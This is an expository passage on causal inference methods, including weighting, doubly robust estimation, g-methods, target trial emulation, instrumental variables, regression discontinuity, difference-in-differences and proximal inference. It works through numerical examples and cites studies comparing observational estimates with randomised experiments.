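A table of success rates is enough when there is one confounder with two values. But when thirty variables are recorded, hardly any two patients are alike, so the analyst needs a statistical model to estimate the missing rates.

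In outcome regression, the analyst fits a function m(a, z) that predicts the outcome from the action and the recorded variables. The analyst then uses it to predict every patient's outcome under each treatment and averages the predictions separately for each treatment. This is the back-door formula with a model in place of the table.

Inverse probability weighting models the action. It weights each case by the inverse of the probability that a similar case would receive the same action. In the kidney-stone data, 87 of the 357 patients with small stones had open surgery, so each counts as 357/87 ≈ 4.1 patients. Each of the 263 open-surgery patients with large stones counts as 343/263 ≈ 1.3. With these weights, the 81 successes on small stones and 192 on large ones count as about 583 successes among 700 patients, or 83%, the same as before.

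Weighting and outcome regression can give different answers once they rely on models. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, applies both to a study of smokers. After ten years, 76.2% of those who had quit were alive, compared with 82.0% of those who hadn't. Older people are more likely to quit and more likely to die, which makes quitting look harmful. When both methods adjust for age, smoking history, exercise and several other variables, weighting estimates survival at 80.7% with quitting and 80.5% without, and outcome regression estimates it at 80.4% and 80.6%. Both confidence intervals for the difference run from roughly −4 to +4 percentage points.

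A doubly robust estimator combines the two models and needs only one of them to be correct. Let e(z) be the modelled probability of receiving treatment 1, and let A be 1 for patients who received it and 0 for the rest. The augmented version of inverse probability weighting estimates E[Y(1)] by averaging this quantity over all patients:

m(1, z) + (A / e(z)) × (Y − m(1, z))

The second term uses the outcome model's errors on treated patients to correct its predictions for everyone. Suppose the model ignores stone size and predicts 78% success for all open surgery. This prediction is about 15 points too low for small stones and 5 points too high for large ones. With correct weights, the correction is 0.51 × 15 − 0.49 × 5 ≈ 5 points, which brings the estimate back to 83%. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero for each stone size, so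 the correction also averages zero.

Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, report Robins's concern that doubly robust methods might fail to remove the bias when there are many continuous confounders, even if they are recorded.

Better machine learning can help with that problem, because it improves m and e. With unlimited data, a flexible enough algorithm would calculate the adjusted difference exactly. But the adjusted difference equals the causal effect only under unconfoundedness, which concerns variables that the algorithm never receives. Suppose the two kidney operations are equally good. Experienced surgeons succeed with 95% of small stones and junior surgeons with 75%, whichever operation they use. If experienced surgeons perform 90% of the open operations on small stones and 60% of the keyhole ones, the success rates will be 93%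 and 87%, as in the real records. Similar made-up numbers reproduce the rates for large stones. Outcome regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimator would all show a 5-point advantage for open surgery that doesn't exist, and a better algorithm would only estimate it more precisely.

Machine learning can make unconfoundedness more plausible indirectly, by adding information to the record. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) suggest that language processing could extract information from medical notes that would take people a long time to read. For example, a note might identify the surgeon, who would otherwise be a hidden cause.

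### When one action affects the next

Agents usually act more than once, and then the same variable can be both a consequence of an earlier action and a confounder for a later one. Robins, who trained as a physician, began working on this problem in 1982. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, he was motivated partly by his experience of adjusting patients' treatment as their condition changed, and partly by a paper about factory workers. Workers who fall ill tend to leave, which ends their exposure to the factory's chemicals, so those with the longest exposure can look the healthiest.

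In medicine, a patient's state depends on the last dose and also affects the next one. An analyst has to adjust for the state to compare patients who did and didn't get the next dose, but this adjustment removes from the estimate the part of the last dose's effect that acts through the state.

Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, illustrate this with invented data on a million people with HIV. Half get a first dose of treatment, regardless of their condition. Doctors then measure each patient's viral load and give a second dose more often when the load is high. The outcome is the final count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per cubic millimetre. A hidden factor affects both the viral load and the final count. In this data, treatment raises the viral load and a high load goes with more CD4 cells, which is medically odd but doesn't affect the argument. The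 true effect of getting both doses instead of neither is 50 cells.

| | Mean count, low load | Mean count, high load | High load in this group | High load after the same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dose | 87.3 | 119.7 | 22% | 39% |
| Both doses | 130.2 | 162.8 | 78% | 61% |

An ordinary regression that leaves out viral load gives 60.9 cells. Patients with a high load were more likely to get the second dose, so 78% of those who had both doses had a high load, compared with 61% of everyone who had the first dose. The regression's estimate of the treatment effect therefore includes the effect of this difference in viral load.

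Including the viral load lowers the estimate to 42.6. Among patients with the same load, the second dose correctly appears to add 25 cells, but the first appears to add only 18, when it also adds 25. The missing 7 cells come from the 21-point rise in the share of patients with a high load, who average 32 more cells than the others. Holding the load fixed leaves out this part of the effect. The load is also a collider between the first dose and the hidden factor, so holding it fixed opens a path from the first dose to the final count through that factor. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that regressions of this kind can show an effect even when the treatment changes nobody's outcome.

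Robins's solution was the g-formula, which for two actions is:

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σ_z E[Y | a₀, z, a₁] P(z | a₀)

Like adjustment for viral load, it averages the mean counts for each load, but it weights them by how common each load is after the first action. For no treatment, this gives 0.61 × 87.3 + 0.39 × 119.7 ≈ 100. For both doses, it gives 0.39 × 130.2 + 0.61 × 162.8 ≈ 150. The difference is 50 cells, which is the correct effect.

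For longer sequences, the g-formula multiplies the probabilities of each new state given the earlier states and actions, multiplies the result by the probability of the outcome given the whole history, and sums these products over all possible histories. It leaves out the probability that the doctor chose each action, which would be part of a history's full probability in the records, because the strategy under study fixes the actions. With a single action and a confounder that comes before it, the g-formula becomes the back-door formula.

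Robins compared suitable records to a trial in which the doctor tosses a coin before every dose, with the coin weighted according to the patient's recorded history. Unconfoundedness and overlap must therefore both hold at each step, given everything recorded up to then. A hidden cause of both the state and the outcome is not a problem as long as it influences the doses only through the record.

Weighting each patient by the inverse probability of her whole sequence of doses also gives 50 cells, although these weights can become very large over long sequences. *Marginal structural models for estimating the effect of highly active antiretroviral therapy* applied this kind of weighting to 1,763 real patients in two American studies. It estimated that a year of continuous treatment raised the CD4 count by 71 cells, which agrees with randomised experiments. An ordinary regression that included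 the patients' latest CD4 count and viral load gave an estimate of only 26 cells.

### Target trial emulation

An analyst can record every confounder and still get the wrong answer by comparing the wrong groups or starting follow-up at the wrong time. Hernán and Robins recommend first writing down the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, called the target trial, and then copying it as closely as the records allow. The protocol covers who is eligible, which treatment strategies to compare, how to assign them, when follow-up starts and ends, the outcome, the effect of interest and the analysis.

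Their example asks whether hormone therapy raises the risk of breast cancer. Women would be eligible if they had reached menopause within the past five years, had never had cancer and had not used hormones for two years. Half would start a combination of two hormones and the rest would take none, and the researchers would count cancers over the next five years. To emulate this trial, an analyst finds women who met the same criteria on some date, groups them by whether they started the hormones then, and counts cancers from that date on. Adjustment for confounders takes the place of randomisation. (A placebo trial is out of reach, because the women in the records knew what they were taking.)

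The date is called time zero, and the design requires eligibility, the choice of treatment and the start of follow-up to all fall on it. When they don't, the result can be immortal time bias. Suppose 1,000 people have the same cancer. 20% of them die in the first six months after diagnosis and 20% of the survivors die in the next six, so 36% die within a year. Half of the patients are due to have an operation at six months that has no effect on survival, but 100 of these 500 die first. An analyst who groups patients by whether they had the operation will count those 100 deaths in the no-surgery group. The surgery group then has 80 deaths among 400 people, or 20%, and the other group has 280 among 600, or 47%. The operation seems to cut the death rate by more than half because patients had to survive six months to join the surgery group.

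The remedy is to group patients using only what was known at time zero. But no patient here had yet had surgery at diagnosis, so every patient's record fits both strategies. Hernán and Robins therefore suggest putting a copy of each patient in both groups and removing a copy once the patient's treatment departs from that group's strategy. The early deaths then count in both groups, and the death rate is 36% in each. If the patients whose copies are removed differ from the rest, the analyst also has to reweight the copies that remain.

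These errors can be large. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which immortal time produced a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning treated patients had the bad outcome at a little over half the rate of the others. Emulating a trial with the same data gave a hazard ratio of 1.12, with an interval that included no effect. In another example, long-term users of statins, which lower cholesterol, had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users. That study had immortal time. It also included people who were already taking statins when follow-up began, so it left out anyone who had fallen ill or stopped earlier. A later emulation compared people who started statins with people who didn't and found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02.

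Such mistakes are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, of which 70% had at least one bias that the investigators' design had introduced. Emulation can prevent these biases, and *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found moderate agreement between emulations and the trials they copied. However, emulation does not correct for a confounder that is missing from the records.

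In September 2025, an international group that included Hernán published TARGET, a 21-item checklist for reporting these studies. Researchers who follow it report each part of the target trial, how they matched it to their data, and the assumptions that a causal reading requires. *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that the journal *PLOS Medicine* would ask researchers to follow the checklist in new emulation studies. A completed checklist makes it easier for readers to notice a badly chosen time zero or an obvious confounder left unadjusted. It does not measure a study's quality, and a study that follows every item can still be confounded.

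## What can natural experiments recover when some causes are unrecorded?

Adjustment fails when an unrecorded cause affects both the action and the outcome and no recorded variable blocks its path. A natural experiment can sometimes help, because the action varies without an experimenter, through something otherwise unrelated to the outcome, such as a lottery, a supply failure or an administrative cutoff. An analyst who uses only that variation doesn't need to know what else influenced the action. But the analyst has to make a different assumption, and the answer often covers only some of the cases.

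### Instruments

Suppose production problems at a factory sometimes leave a hospital short of a drug. In weeks with a full supply, 50% of patients with a certain illness get the drug and 46% recover. In shortage weeks, 20% get it and 40% recover. Doctors decide who gets the drug, partly from impressions they don't write down, so treated and untreated patients may differ in ways the records don't show. But the factory's problems don't affect who falls ill, so patients in shortage weeks should be much like patients in other weeks. The supply may therefore serve as an instrument, since it changes how many patients get the drug and seems to have no other connection with recovery.

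A full supply adds 30 points to the treatment rate and 6 points to the recovery rate. If the extra treatment caused all the extra recoveries, its effect was:

(0.46 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20

This is the Wald ratio. With Z for the instrument, A for the action and Y for the outcome, the general formula is:

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0])

For an instrument with more than two values, it becomes Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(A, Z).

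The patients fall into three groups, depending on whether they would get the drug in each kind of week. About 20% would get it even in a shortage, and 50% would not get it even in a normal week. The supply can't affect the recovery of either group, because it doesn't change their treatment. The remaining 30% are compliers, meaning people whose action the instrument changes. All 6 points of extra recovery come from them, so the drug raises their recovery rate by 20 points. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the local average treatment effect. Nobody can list the compliers, since a patient who got the drug in a normal week might have got it in a shortage too.

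The calculation assumes that no patient gets the drug only in a shortage. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed that without some such condition, even a valid instrument doesn't identify any meaningful average effect. Suppose that during shortages a committee reviews every case and gives the drug to some very sick patients whom the doctors had overlooked. If 40% of patients get the drug only when it is plentiful and 10% only when it is scarce, a full supply still raises the treatment rate by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that the drug raises the recovery rate by 5 points in the first group and 60 points in the second. A full supply then changes overall recovery by 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −4 points, so the Wald ratio is −4/30 ≈ −0.13, even though the drug harms nobody.

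### The Vietnam draft lottery

Angrist (1990), in *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery*, used the draft lottery as an instrument to estimate how military service affected men's later pay. Simply comparing veterans with other men is unreliable because men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist. But from 1970 the United States decided whom to call up first by drawing birthdays at random. Each birthday got a number from 1 to 365, and only men with numbers up to a ceiling that the Defense Department later announced were eligible for the draft. For men born in 1950, the ceiling was 195.

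Among white men born in 1950, 35.3% of those eligible served, compared with 19.3% of the others. Some eligible men failed the medical or the aptitude test, and some ineligible men volunteered. In 1981, eligible men earned $488 less on average. Dividing this by the 15.9-point difference in service gives a loss of about $3,070 for each man who served because of the lottery, with a standard error of about $1,490. Combining several birth years and years of earnings, Angrist put the loss at roughly 15% of white veterans' pay in the early 1980s, about what they would have lost by having two years less civilian work experience. For men of other races, the lottery made less difference to who served, and the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

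The compliers here are the men who were drafted or who enlisted because they expected to be drafted. They made up 16% of white men born in 1950 and about 45% of the draft-eligible men in that group who served. The estimate doesn't cover men who would have volunteered anyway.

Because the lottery numbers were random, eligible and ineligible men should have been alike on average at the start, and earnings data are consistent with this. In 1969, before the lottery, the average earnings of the two groups of men born in 1950 were within $2 of each other. This comparison is a placebo test, which runs the same analysis on an outcome the action cannot have affected.

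The draft numbers were random, but they could still have affected pay in ways other than through military service. A man with a low number might have stayed in college to avoid the draft. Angrist points out that extra schooling usually raises pay, so this would make the true cost of service larger than the estimate. Men born in 1953 received numbers but were never drafted. Among white men in this group, a low number made little difference to later earnings, which suggests that the numbers themselves did not affect pay. But these men also had less reason to stay in college, so they are a weaker test of the schooling effect.

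### When the instrument has another route to the outcome

Suppose the factory trouble also delays an antibiotic, and that delay alone lowers recovery by 3 points in shortage weeks. The records would look the same as before, but only the other 3 points would come from the drug. Its true effect on compliers would then be 0.03/0.30 = 0.10, half the estimate.

A weak instrument, which barely changes the action, makes such errors larger. If shortages lowered the treatment rate by only 5 percentage points, the same delay would add 0.03/0.05 = 0.60 to the estimate. When the action has the same effect on everyone, the Wald ratio converges to the true effect plus Cov(Z, ε)/Cov(A, Z), where ε is everything else that influences the outcome. If Cov(A, Z) is small, this error can be larger than the one the instrument was supposed to remove.

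Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, looked for signs of this problem in published research. They found 114 articles in three leading journals that relied on an instrument and reproduced a main result from 67 of them, which contained 70 designs. In 60% of the designs, researchers justified the instrument with theory or background knowledge. One study used rainfall around election day as an instrument for the parties' vote shares.

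Lal and colleagues found that the instrument gave a larger estimate than an ordinary regression in 68 of the 70 designs, and one at least five times as large in 24. This is suspicious, because researchers usually turn to an instrument when they fear that the ordinary estimate is too large. Researchers said they believed it was too small in only 21% of the studies. Among the 58 designs where nobody had randomised the instrument, the gap between the two estimates tended to be widest where the instrument was weakest, as one would expect if many instruments had small effects on the outcome that didn't pass through the treatment. There was almost no such pattern among the 12 designs with a randomised instrument.

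Publication bias may account for part of the gap. The instrumental estimates typically had standard errors 3.8 times as large as the ordinary ones, so they had to be large to reach statistical significance and get published. Compliers may also respond more strongly than other people, but Lal and colleagues calculated that effects would have to vary implausibly widely for this to explain the whole gap. When they repeated the significance tests with methods better suited to instruments, the estimates were not statistically significant in 17% to 35% of the designs, depending on the method, compared with 10% as originally reported. These findings don't show which particular estimates are wrong.

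### Cutoffs

Many organisations decide on an action by checking whether a score passes a cutoff. Suppose a hospital moves patients to a high-care ward if they score 60 or more on a 100-point risk scale. There is no overlap, because every patient in the ward has a higher score than every patient outside it. But a patient who scores 60 is nearly the same as one who scores 59, so any sudden change in survival between them is probably due to the ward. The regression discontinuity design estimates this jump. With X for the score and c for the cutoff, the effect is:

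lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The two terms are the average outcomes as the score approaches the cutoff from above and from below. The design assumes continuity, meaning that the average of each potential outcome doesn't jump at the cutoff. Hidden causes can be related to the score as long as they don't jump there either. If staff sometimes break the rule, the analyst uses the cutoff as an instrument, dividing the jump in survival by the jump in the share of patients moved to the ward.

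Continuity fails if people can control their scores precisely. A nurse worried about a patient might round a 59 up to 60, which would make patients just above the cutoff sicker than their scores suggest. Continuity also fails if something else changes at the cutoff. In the invented clinic where the oldest fifth of patients got a different treatment, the chance of recovery under either treatment fell to zero at exactly the age where the physicians switched. Anyone comparing patients on either side of that age would have attributed the effect of age to the treatment.

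Even when continuity holds, the estimate applies only to cases at the cutoff. The jump at 60 doesn't show how the ward would affect a patient who scores 20, or how a patient who scores 90 would manage without it.

Estimating the jump takes a lot of data because few cases lie close to the cutoff. Suppose survival falls by one percentage point for each extra point of risk, and being treated in the ward raises it by six. Survival will be four percentage points lower among patients who score 60 to 69 than among those who score 50 to 59, because their risk is 10 points higher on average. Comparing scores of 60 and 61 with 58 and 59 shows a benefit of four percentage points, which is closer to the true six but uses only a fifth of those patients. Analysts usually fit a line on each side of the cutoff to remove the remaining error, which works if the true relationship between risk and survival is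 nearly straight over the range they include.

*On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (Stommes, Aronow and Sävje, 2021) collected all 45 studies that used the design in three political science journals from 2009 to 2018. A result usually counts as statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Among the main results within 20% of that threshold, 14 were above it and 5 below, which suggests that insignificant results tended to go unpublished. When Stommes and colleagues reanalysed 25 of the studies with a modern method, the estimates changed little overall but the standard errors grew.

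Small samples seem to be the main problem. About 70% of the studies used election results, often to compare candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost, and close elections are scarce. Stommes and colleagues calculated that only 22% of the analyses had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which many researchers would consider worth knowing. If only the statistically significant results from such samples are published, those results will tend to exaggerate the effect even when continuity holds.

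### Before and after

Suppose a company installs new scheduling software in some of its warehouses. Errors there fall from 20 to 16 per thousand orders, while errors in its other warehouses fall from 8 to 6. The difference-in-differences estimate of the software's effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

(16 − 20) − (6 − 8) = −2

Subtracting each warehouse's earlier error rate removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as an awkward building, even if nobody recorded it. Subtracting the change in the other warehouses removes the influence of anything that affects all of them equally, such as a quiet season. What remains is the average effect on the warehouses that got the software, provided that their errors would otherwise have changed by the same amount as in the others. This assumption is called parallel trends:

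E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | treated] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | untreated]

A hidden cause that changes over time can bias the estimate. For example, managers might install the software where errors have just shot up, and many of those errors would have gone away without it.

The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. In the untreated warehouses, errors fell by 2 per thousand, or 25%. A 25% fall in the treated warehouses would have brought their errors down to 15 per thousand, but they had 16. By this measure, the software added one error per thousand instead of preventing two. Choosing between these answers requires some knowledge of how errors arise.

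#### Why a passed test doesn't prove parallel trends

Researchers commonly check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the treatment. According to *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020), the value of this check depends on which periods the parallel trends assumption covers. If it covers every period, diverging trends before the treatment contradict it. If it covers only the periods from the treatment onwards, the earlier trends are indirect evidence, like a placebo test. Either way, nobody can observe how the treated group would have changed afterwards without the treatment.

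The check for diverging trends before treatment can also miss a trend that is already there. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reports simulations modelled on papers in three leading economics journals. Diverging trends that the usual tests would catch only half the time often produced errors at least as large as the estimated effect.

*Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) showed that an estimate can even be worse when the data pass the test. Suppose the gap between two groups grows from 5 to 6 to 7 over three months, and a treatment after the second month does nothing. Comparing the third month with the second gives a false effect of 1. If a chance error makes the second month's gap look like 5, the gap before the treatment seems constant, so the data pass the test, and the false effect doubles to 2.

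The test still helps catch large violations. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports a simulation in which the treatment had no effect but the groups drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation per period. The analysis found a significant effect in 72% of all samples and in 25% of those that passed the test. If the trends had been parallel, the rate should have been about 5%.

#### Staggered rollouts

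When sites adopt a treatment at different times, the usual regression can be biased even if trends are parallel, because it sometimes compares sites that are just getting the treatment with sites that already have it. Suppose the benefit is 1 in a site's first month and 3 in its second. When a late site adopts, it improves by 1, while a site that adopted a month earlier improves by 2. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of −1, although the treatment helped both sites. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains that in such designs the regression is unbiased only if trends are parallel and the effect is the same for all groups at all times. Newer methods avoid the problem by comparing treated sites only with sites that don't yet have the treatment.

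*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 49 studies from the same three political science journals. One of the newer methods could be applied to all 49 and never reversed the sign of the original estimate. But its estimates were usually less precise, and the number of studies without a significant effect rose from 1 to 12.

Possible violations of parallel trends were a more serious concern. In at least six studies, the trends before treatment made the assumption look highly implausible. Chiu and colleagues then tested how large a violation the other results could withstand, using the 42 studies with enough data from before the treatment. They subtracted any gap in trends present just before the treatment, and allowed this gap to change from one period to the next by up to half the largest change seen earlier. Only eight of the 42 studies could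 still rule out an effect of zero. The other 34 might well be right, but their data can't distinguish a real effect from a modest drift between the groups.

### A recorded mechanism

Sometimes the records contain the step by which the action produces its effect, and this can be enough even when the confounder is hidden. Consider again the chemical plant whose operators open a relief valve when they sense trouble. Suppose a hidden disturbance is present half the time, and the operators command the valve to open in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others. The valve obeys 90% of commands and otherwise does the opposite, for reasons unrelated to the disturbance. The log would look like this:

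| Command | Valve position | Share of cases with this command | Dangerous pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 90% | 58% |
| Open | Shut | 10% | 78% |
| Shut | Open | 10% | 22% |
| Shut | Shut | 90% | 42% |

Overall, dangerous pressure follows 60% of commands to open the valve and 40% of commands to keep it shut, so opening the valve looks dangerous. Front-door adjustment corrects this in three steps:

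1. Find the effect of the command on the valve. Nothing confounds this step, so the valve is open 90% of the time after one command and 10% of the time after the other.
2. Find the effect of the valve on the pressure, adjusting for the command. Half of all commands are to open the valve, so the danger is 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 22 = 40% with the valve open and 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 42 = 60% with it shut.
3. Combine the two. A command to open leads to danger in 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42% of cases, and a command to shut in 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 58%.

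Commanding the valve to open therefore lowers the risk by 16 points, and this is the average effect over all cases. With m for the valve's position, the formula is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

In *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, Wu and Robeva (2026) set out three conditions for the formula. The recorded step must carry the whole effect of the action, no back-door path may be open between the action and that step, and the action must block every back-door path between that step and the outcome. They also prove that the formula sometimes holds when the back-door conditions fail, but can't be relied on if part of the effect bypasses the recorded step. In the plant, such a bypass would exist if a command to open the valve also sounded an alarm that made somebody turn down the heat. Another likely failure is that high pressure makes the valve stick, because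 the disturbance would then affect both the valve's position and the outcome.

The method also needs some variation in the mechanism. If the valve always moved to the commanded position, nobody could use the log to separate the effect of the valve from the effect of the disturbance that led to the command.

### Proxies for the hidden cause

In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui (2020) argue that recorded variables are usually, at best, imperfect proxies for the hidden causes of people's choices. Ordinary adjustment for such proxies leaves some of the confounding in place. Their method, proximal inference, can remove the rest if there are two suitable kinds of proxy.

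Suppose the plant doesn't record the valve's position but has two sensors, V and W, that each detect the disturbance correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors. Ordinary adjustment for both sensors still makes opening the valve look harmful, with a 52% risk after a command to open and 48% after a command to shut.

Proximal inference first uses V to estimate how the risk of dangerous pressure changes with W. Among cases with the same command, W signals more often and dangerous pressure is more common when V signals a disturbance. In this example, each extra percentage point in how often W signals goes with one extra point of risk. W signals in 68% of cases with a command to open, 32% of cases with a command to shut, and 50% of all cases. The method adjusts both risks to the overall 50% rate by subtracting 18 points from the 60% risk after a command to open and adding 18 to the 40%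 risk after a command to shut. This gives the correct risks, 42% and 58%.

In general, the analyst looks for a bridge function h such that E[Y | A, V] = E[h(A, W) | A, V]. *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025) gives the conditions under which E[Y | do(a)] equals the average of h(a, W) over all cases. V must be unrelated to the outcome once the action and the hidden cause are fixed, and W must be unrelated to the action and to V once the hidden cause is fixed. The proxies must also vary enough with the hidden cause, a condition called completeness. For example, two on/off sensors can't meet this condition if the hidden cause has ten levels.

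The correction usually fails because a proxy is of the wrong kind. It would be wrong, for example, if opening the valve shook the sensor W, or if both sensors failed in the same hot weather. *Proximal Causal Learning of Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (2023) describes how an analyst must sort the recorded variables into ordinary confounders, proxies on the action side and proxies on the outcome side. Sorting them requires knowing why each variable is related to the others.

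### What do-calculus adds

Back-door and front-door adjustment are only two of the formulas that a causal graph may permit. Pearl's do-calculus is a general method for finding such formulas. It has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·), each of which applies when the graph meets a certain condition. The first drops an observation that carries no further information about the outcome. The second replaces setting a variable with observing it, if no open back-door path connects the variable to the outcome. The third removes an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

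These rules produce the front-door formula. The analyst begins by splitting the effect of the command according to the valve's position:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m)

No back-door path connects the command and the valve, so P(m | do(x)) equals P(m | x). Once somebody has set the command, seeing the valve in a position predicts the same pressure as moving it there, and the command affects the pressure only through the valve. Therefore, P(y | do(x), m) equals P(y | do(m)), which the analyst can calculate by adjusting for the command.

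Wu and Robeva explain that do-calculus is complete, meaning that if an effect can be identified from a graph, some finite sequence of do-calculus rules and ordinary probability calculations leads to a formula without do(·). Shpitser and Pearl's identification algorithm is based on this result, but it needs the full graph, and people rarely know a system in enough detail to draw one.

The records may still be useful when the algorithm finds no formula. For the graph of an instrument with a hidden confounder, the algorithm reports that the effect of the action isn't identifiable. This is correct, because the graph doesn't rule out patients who get the drug only in a shortage, and it doesn't specify how the effect differs between compliers and everyone else. The Wald ratio relies on an additional assumption that isn't in the graph. Continuity at a cutoff, parallel trends and the completeness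 of proxies are also assumptions that the graph doesn't contain.

### Accidents in an agent's records

Suppose a software agent takes over a customer-service desk from staff who decided which requests to send to a specialist. Requests sent to a specialist ended badly more often than others, but the staff sent the hardest ones, and nobody recorded how hard each request seemed. The log might still contain cases where chance, rather than difficulty, determined whether a request went to a specialist, and the agent could learn from those.

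| Accident | Method | Whose effect | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link to the specialists sometimes went down | Instrument | Requests that staff would normally have sent | The link failed at busy times, when all service was worse |
| A load balancer assigned requests at random to two teams, one of which used specialists more | Instrument | Requests that only that team would have sent | The teams also differed in skill |
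| Only orders of $500 or more were eligible for a specialist | Regression discontinuity | Orders close to $500 | Large orders also got free delivery from $500 |
| Specialists became available in one region after another | Difference-in-differences | Regions that had specialists, after they arrived | Regions with rising complaints got them first |

An outage that makes an action impossible is especially informative. No request can reach a specialist while it lasts, so the compliers are all the requests that would normally have gone to one. But outages are rarely completely random, so the agent would need to find out why the link failed and whether the requests arriving at the time were similar to those at other times. It would also need to check how a load balancer assigns requests, since many send returning customers to the same place or choose the least busy server instead of choosing at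 random.

Recognising a natural experiment is easier than analysing it correctly. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested a language model on 174 causal questions about real datasets, many of them from studies that Lal, Stommes, Chiu and their colleagues had reanalysed. The model chose the right general method 81% of the time, but got every part of the design right, including the variables to adjust for, only 38% of the time.

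### When a local effect doesn't answer the question

A valid natural experiment shows what happened to the cases whose action it changed, but the agent may be considering an action that affects other cases. In the drug example, the estimate is exactly what a hospital needs to decide whether to keep a reserve stock. A reserve would prevent shortages and so change the treatment of the compliers, which would raise the recovery rate by 6 points in weeks that would otherwise have had a shortage.

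The estimate doesn't help if the hospital instead considers giving the drug to everyone. Compared with a normal week, this would change treatment only for the 50% of patients who don't get the drug even when it is plentiful, and the shortages provide no information about its effect on them. Their doctors may be withholding it because they expect dangerous side effects. An agent that applied the 20-point benefit to these patients would predict a 10-point rise in overall recovery, but recovery could actually fall.

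The same problem arises with a cutoff. The jump in survival at a risk score of 60 is good evidence about lowering the cutoff to 59, but not about lowering it to 20. Similarly, a difference-in-differences estimate from the warehouses that got the software first may not apply to the others, especially if managers began with the warehouses where they expected it to help most.

The effect can also change with time or scale. *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription* (2011) used the draft lottery again with earnings data up to 2007 and found that the loss of pay was no longer substantial by the early 1990s. At the customer-service desk, a specialist may do well with the few extra requests that one team sends, but specialists would have less time for each request if the agent sent them all of them.

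## How closely do observational estimates match randomised experiments?

The assumptions behind adjustment and natural experiments mostly concern things nobody can observe, so an analyst can't confirm them from the records alone. But a randomised experiment on the same question can provide a benchmark. In the most direct test, a researcher keeps the people who received the treatment in the experiment, replaces the randomised control group with people who went untreated for other reasons, and checks whether the adjusted estimate matches the experiment's result. Waddington and colleagues, who reviewed such tests, note that comparing separate studies is less direct because the participants, setting and treatment may differ as well as the method.

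### Job training

The National Supported Work program of the 1970s gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training and then helped them look for work. Its evaluation randomly assigned about half of the people in it to a control group, so in 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde could use it to test the standard statistical methods of the time. He kept the trainees and replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). In the experiment, training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. With the survey groups, the standard methods often produced estimates of large losses, and the estimates varied widely from one regression to another. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data did little to identify the more accurate ones.

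Thirteen years later, Dehejia and Wahba came to the opposite conclusion. They used the 185 trainees and 260 controls whose 1974 earnings were on record. Training had raised earnings by $1,794 in this group. For each man they estimated a propensity score, the probability that someone with his characteristics would be a trainee, and compared trainees only with men from the survey data who had similar scores. Their estimates of the effect of training were close to $1,794.

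Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed these data with nine adjustment methods, from ordinary regression to doubly robust machine learning. All nine adjusted for the same ten characteristics, including age, schooling, race, marriage and earlier earnings.

| | CPS men as comparison | PSID men as comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparison men | 15,922 | 2,490 |
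| Their average earnings in 1975 (trainees: $1,530) | $13,650 | $19,060 |
| Raw difference in 1978 earnings | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Adjusted estimates (experiment: $1,794) | All positive, several near $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Experimental result after trimming | $1,911 | $306 |
| Adjusted estimates after trimming | Centred on $1,911 | All negative |

Trimming means dropping people who have no close counterpart in the other group. It removes some trainees, so the experimental benchmark changes too.

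The raw differences are so far off because most men in the surveys had steady jobs. Adjustment removed most of this error. The raw PSID figure is $16,998 below the benchmark, while the lowest adjusted estimate, $4, is only $1,790 below it, so even that method got rid of 89% of the error. But the remaining 11% was as large as the effect itself, and anyone who relied on the $4 estimate would have concluded that the training was useless. The share of the bias that a method removes therefore matters less than how the remainder compares with the effect. (With only 185 trainees, chance may also account for some of the differences. The trimmed PSID estimates have the wrong sign, but they are not significantly different from $306.)

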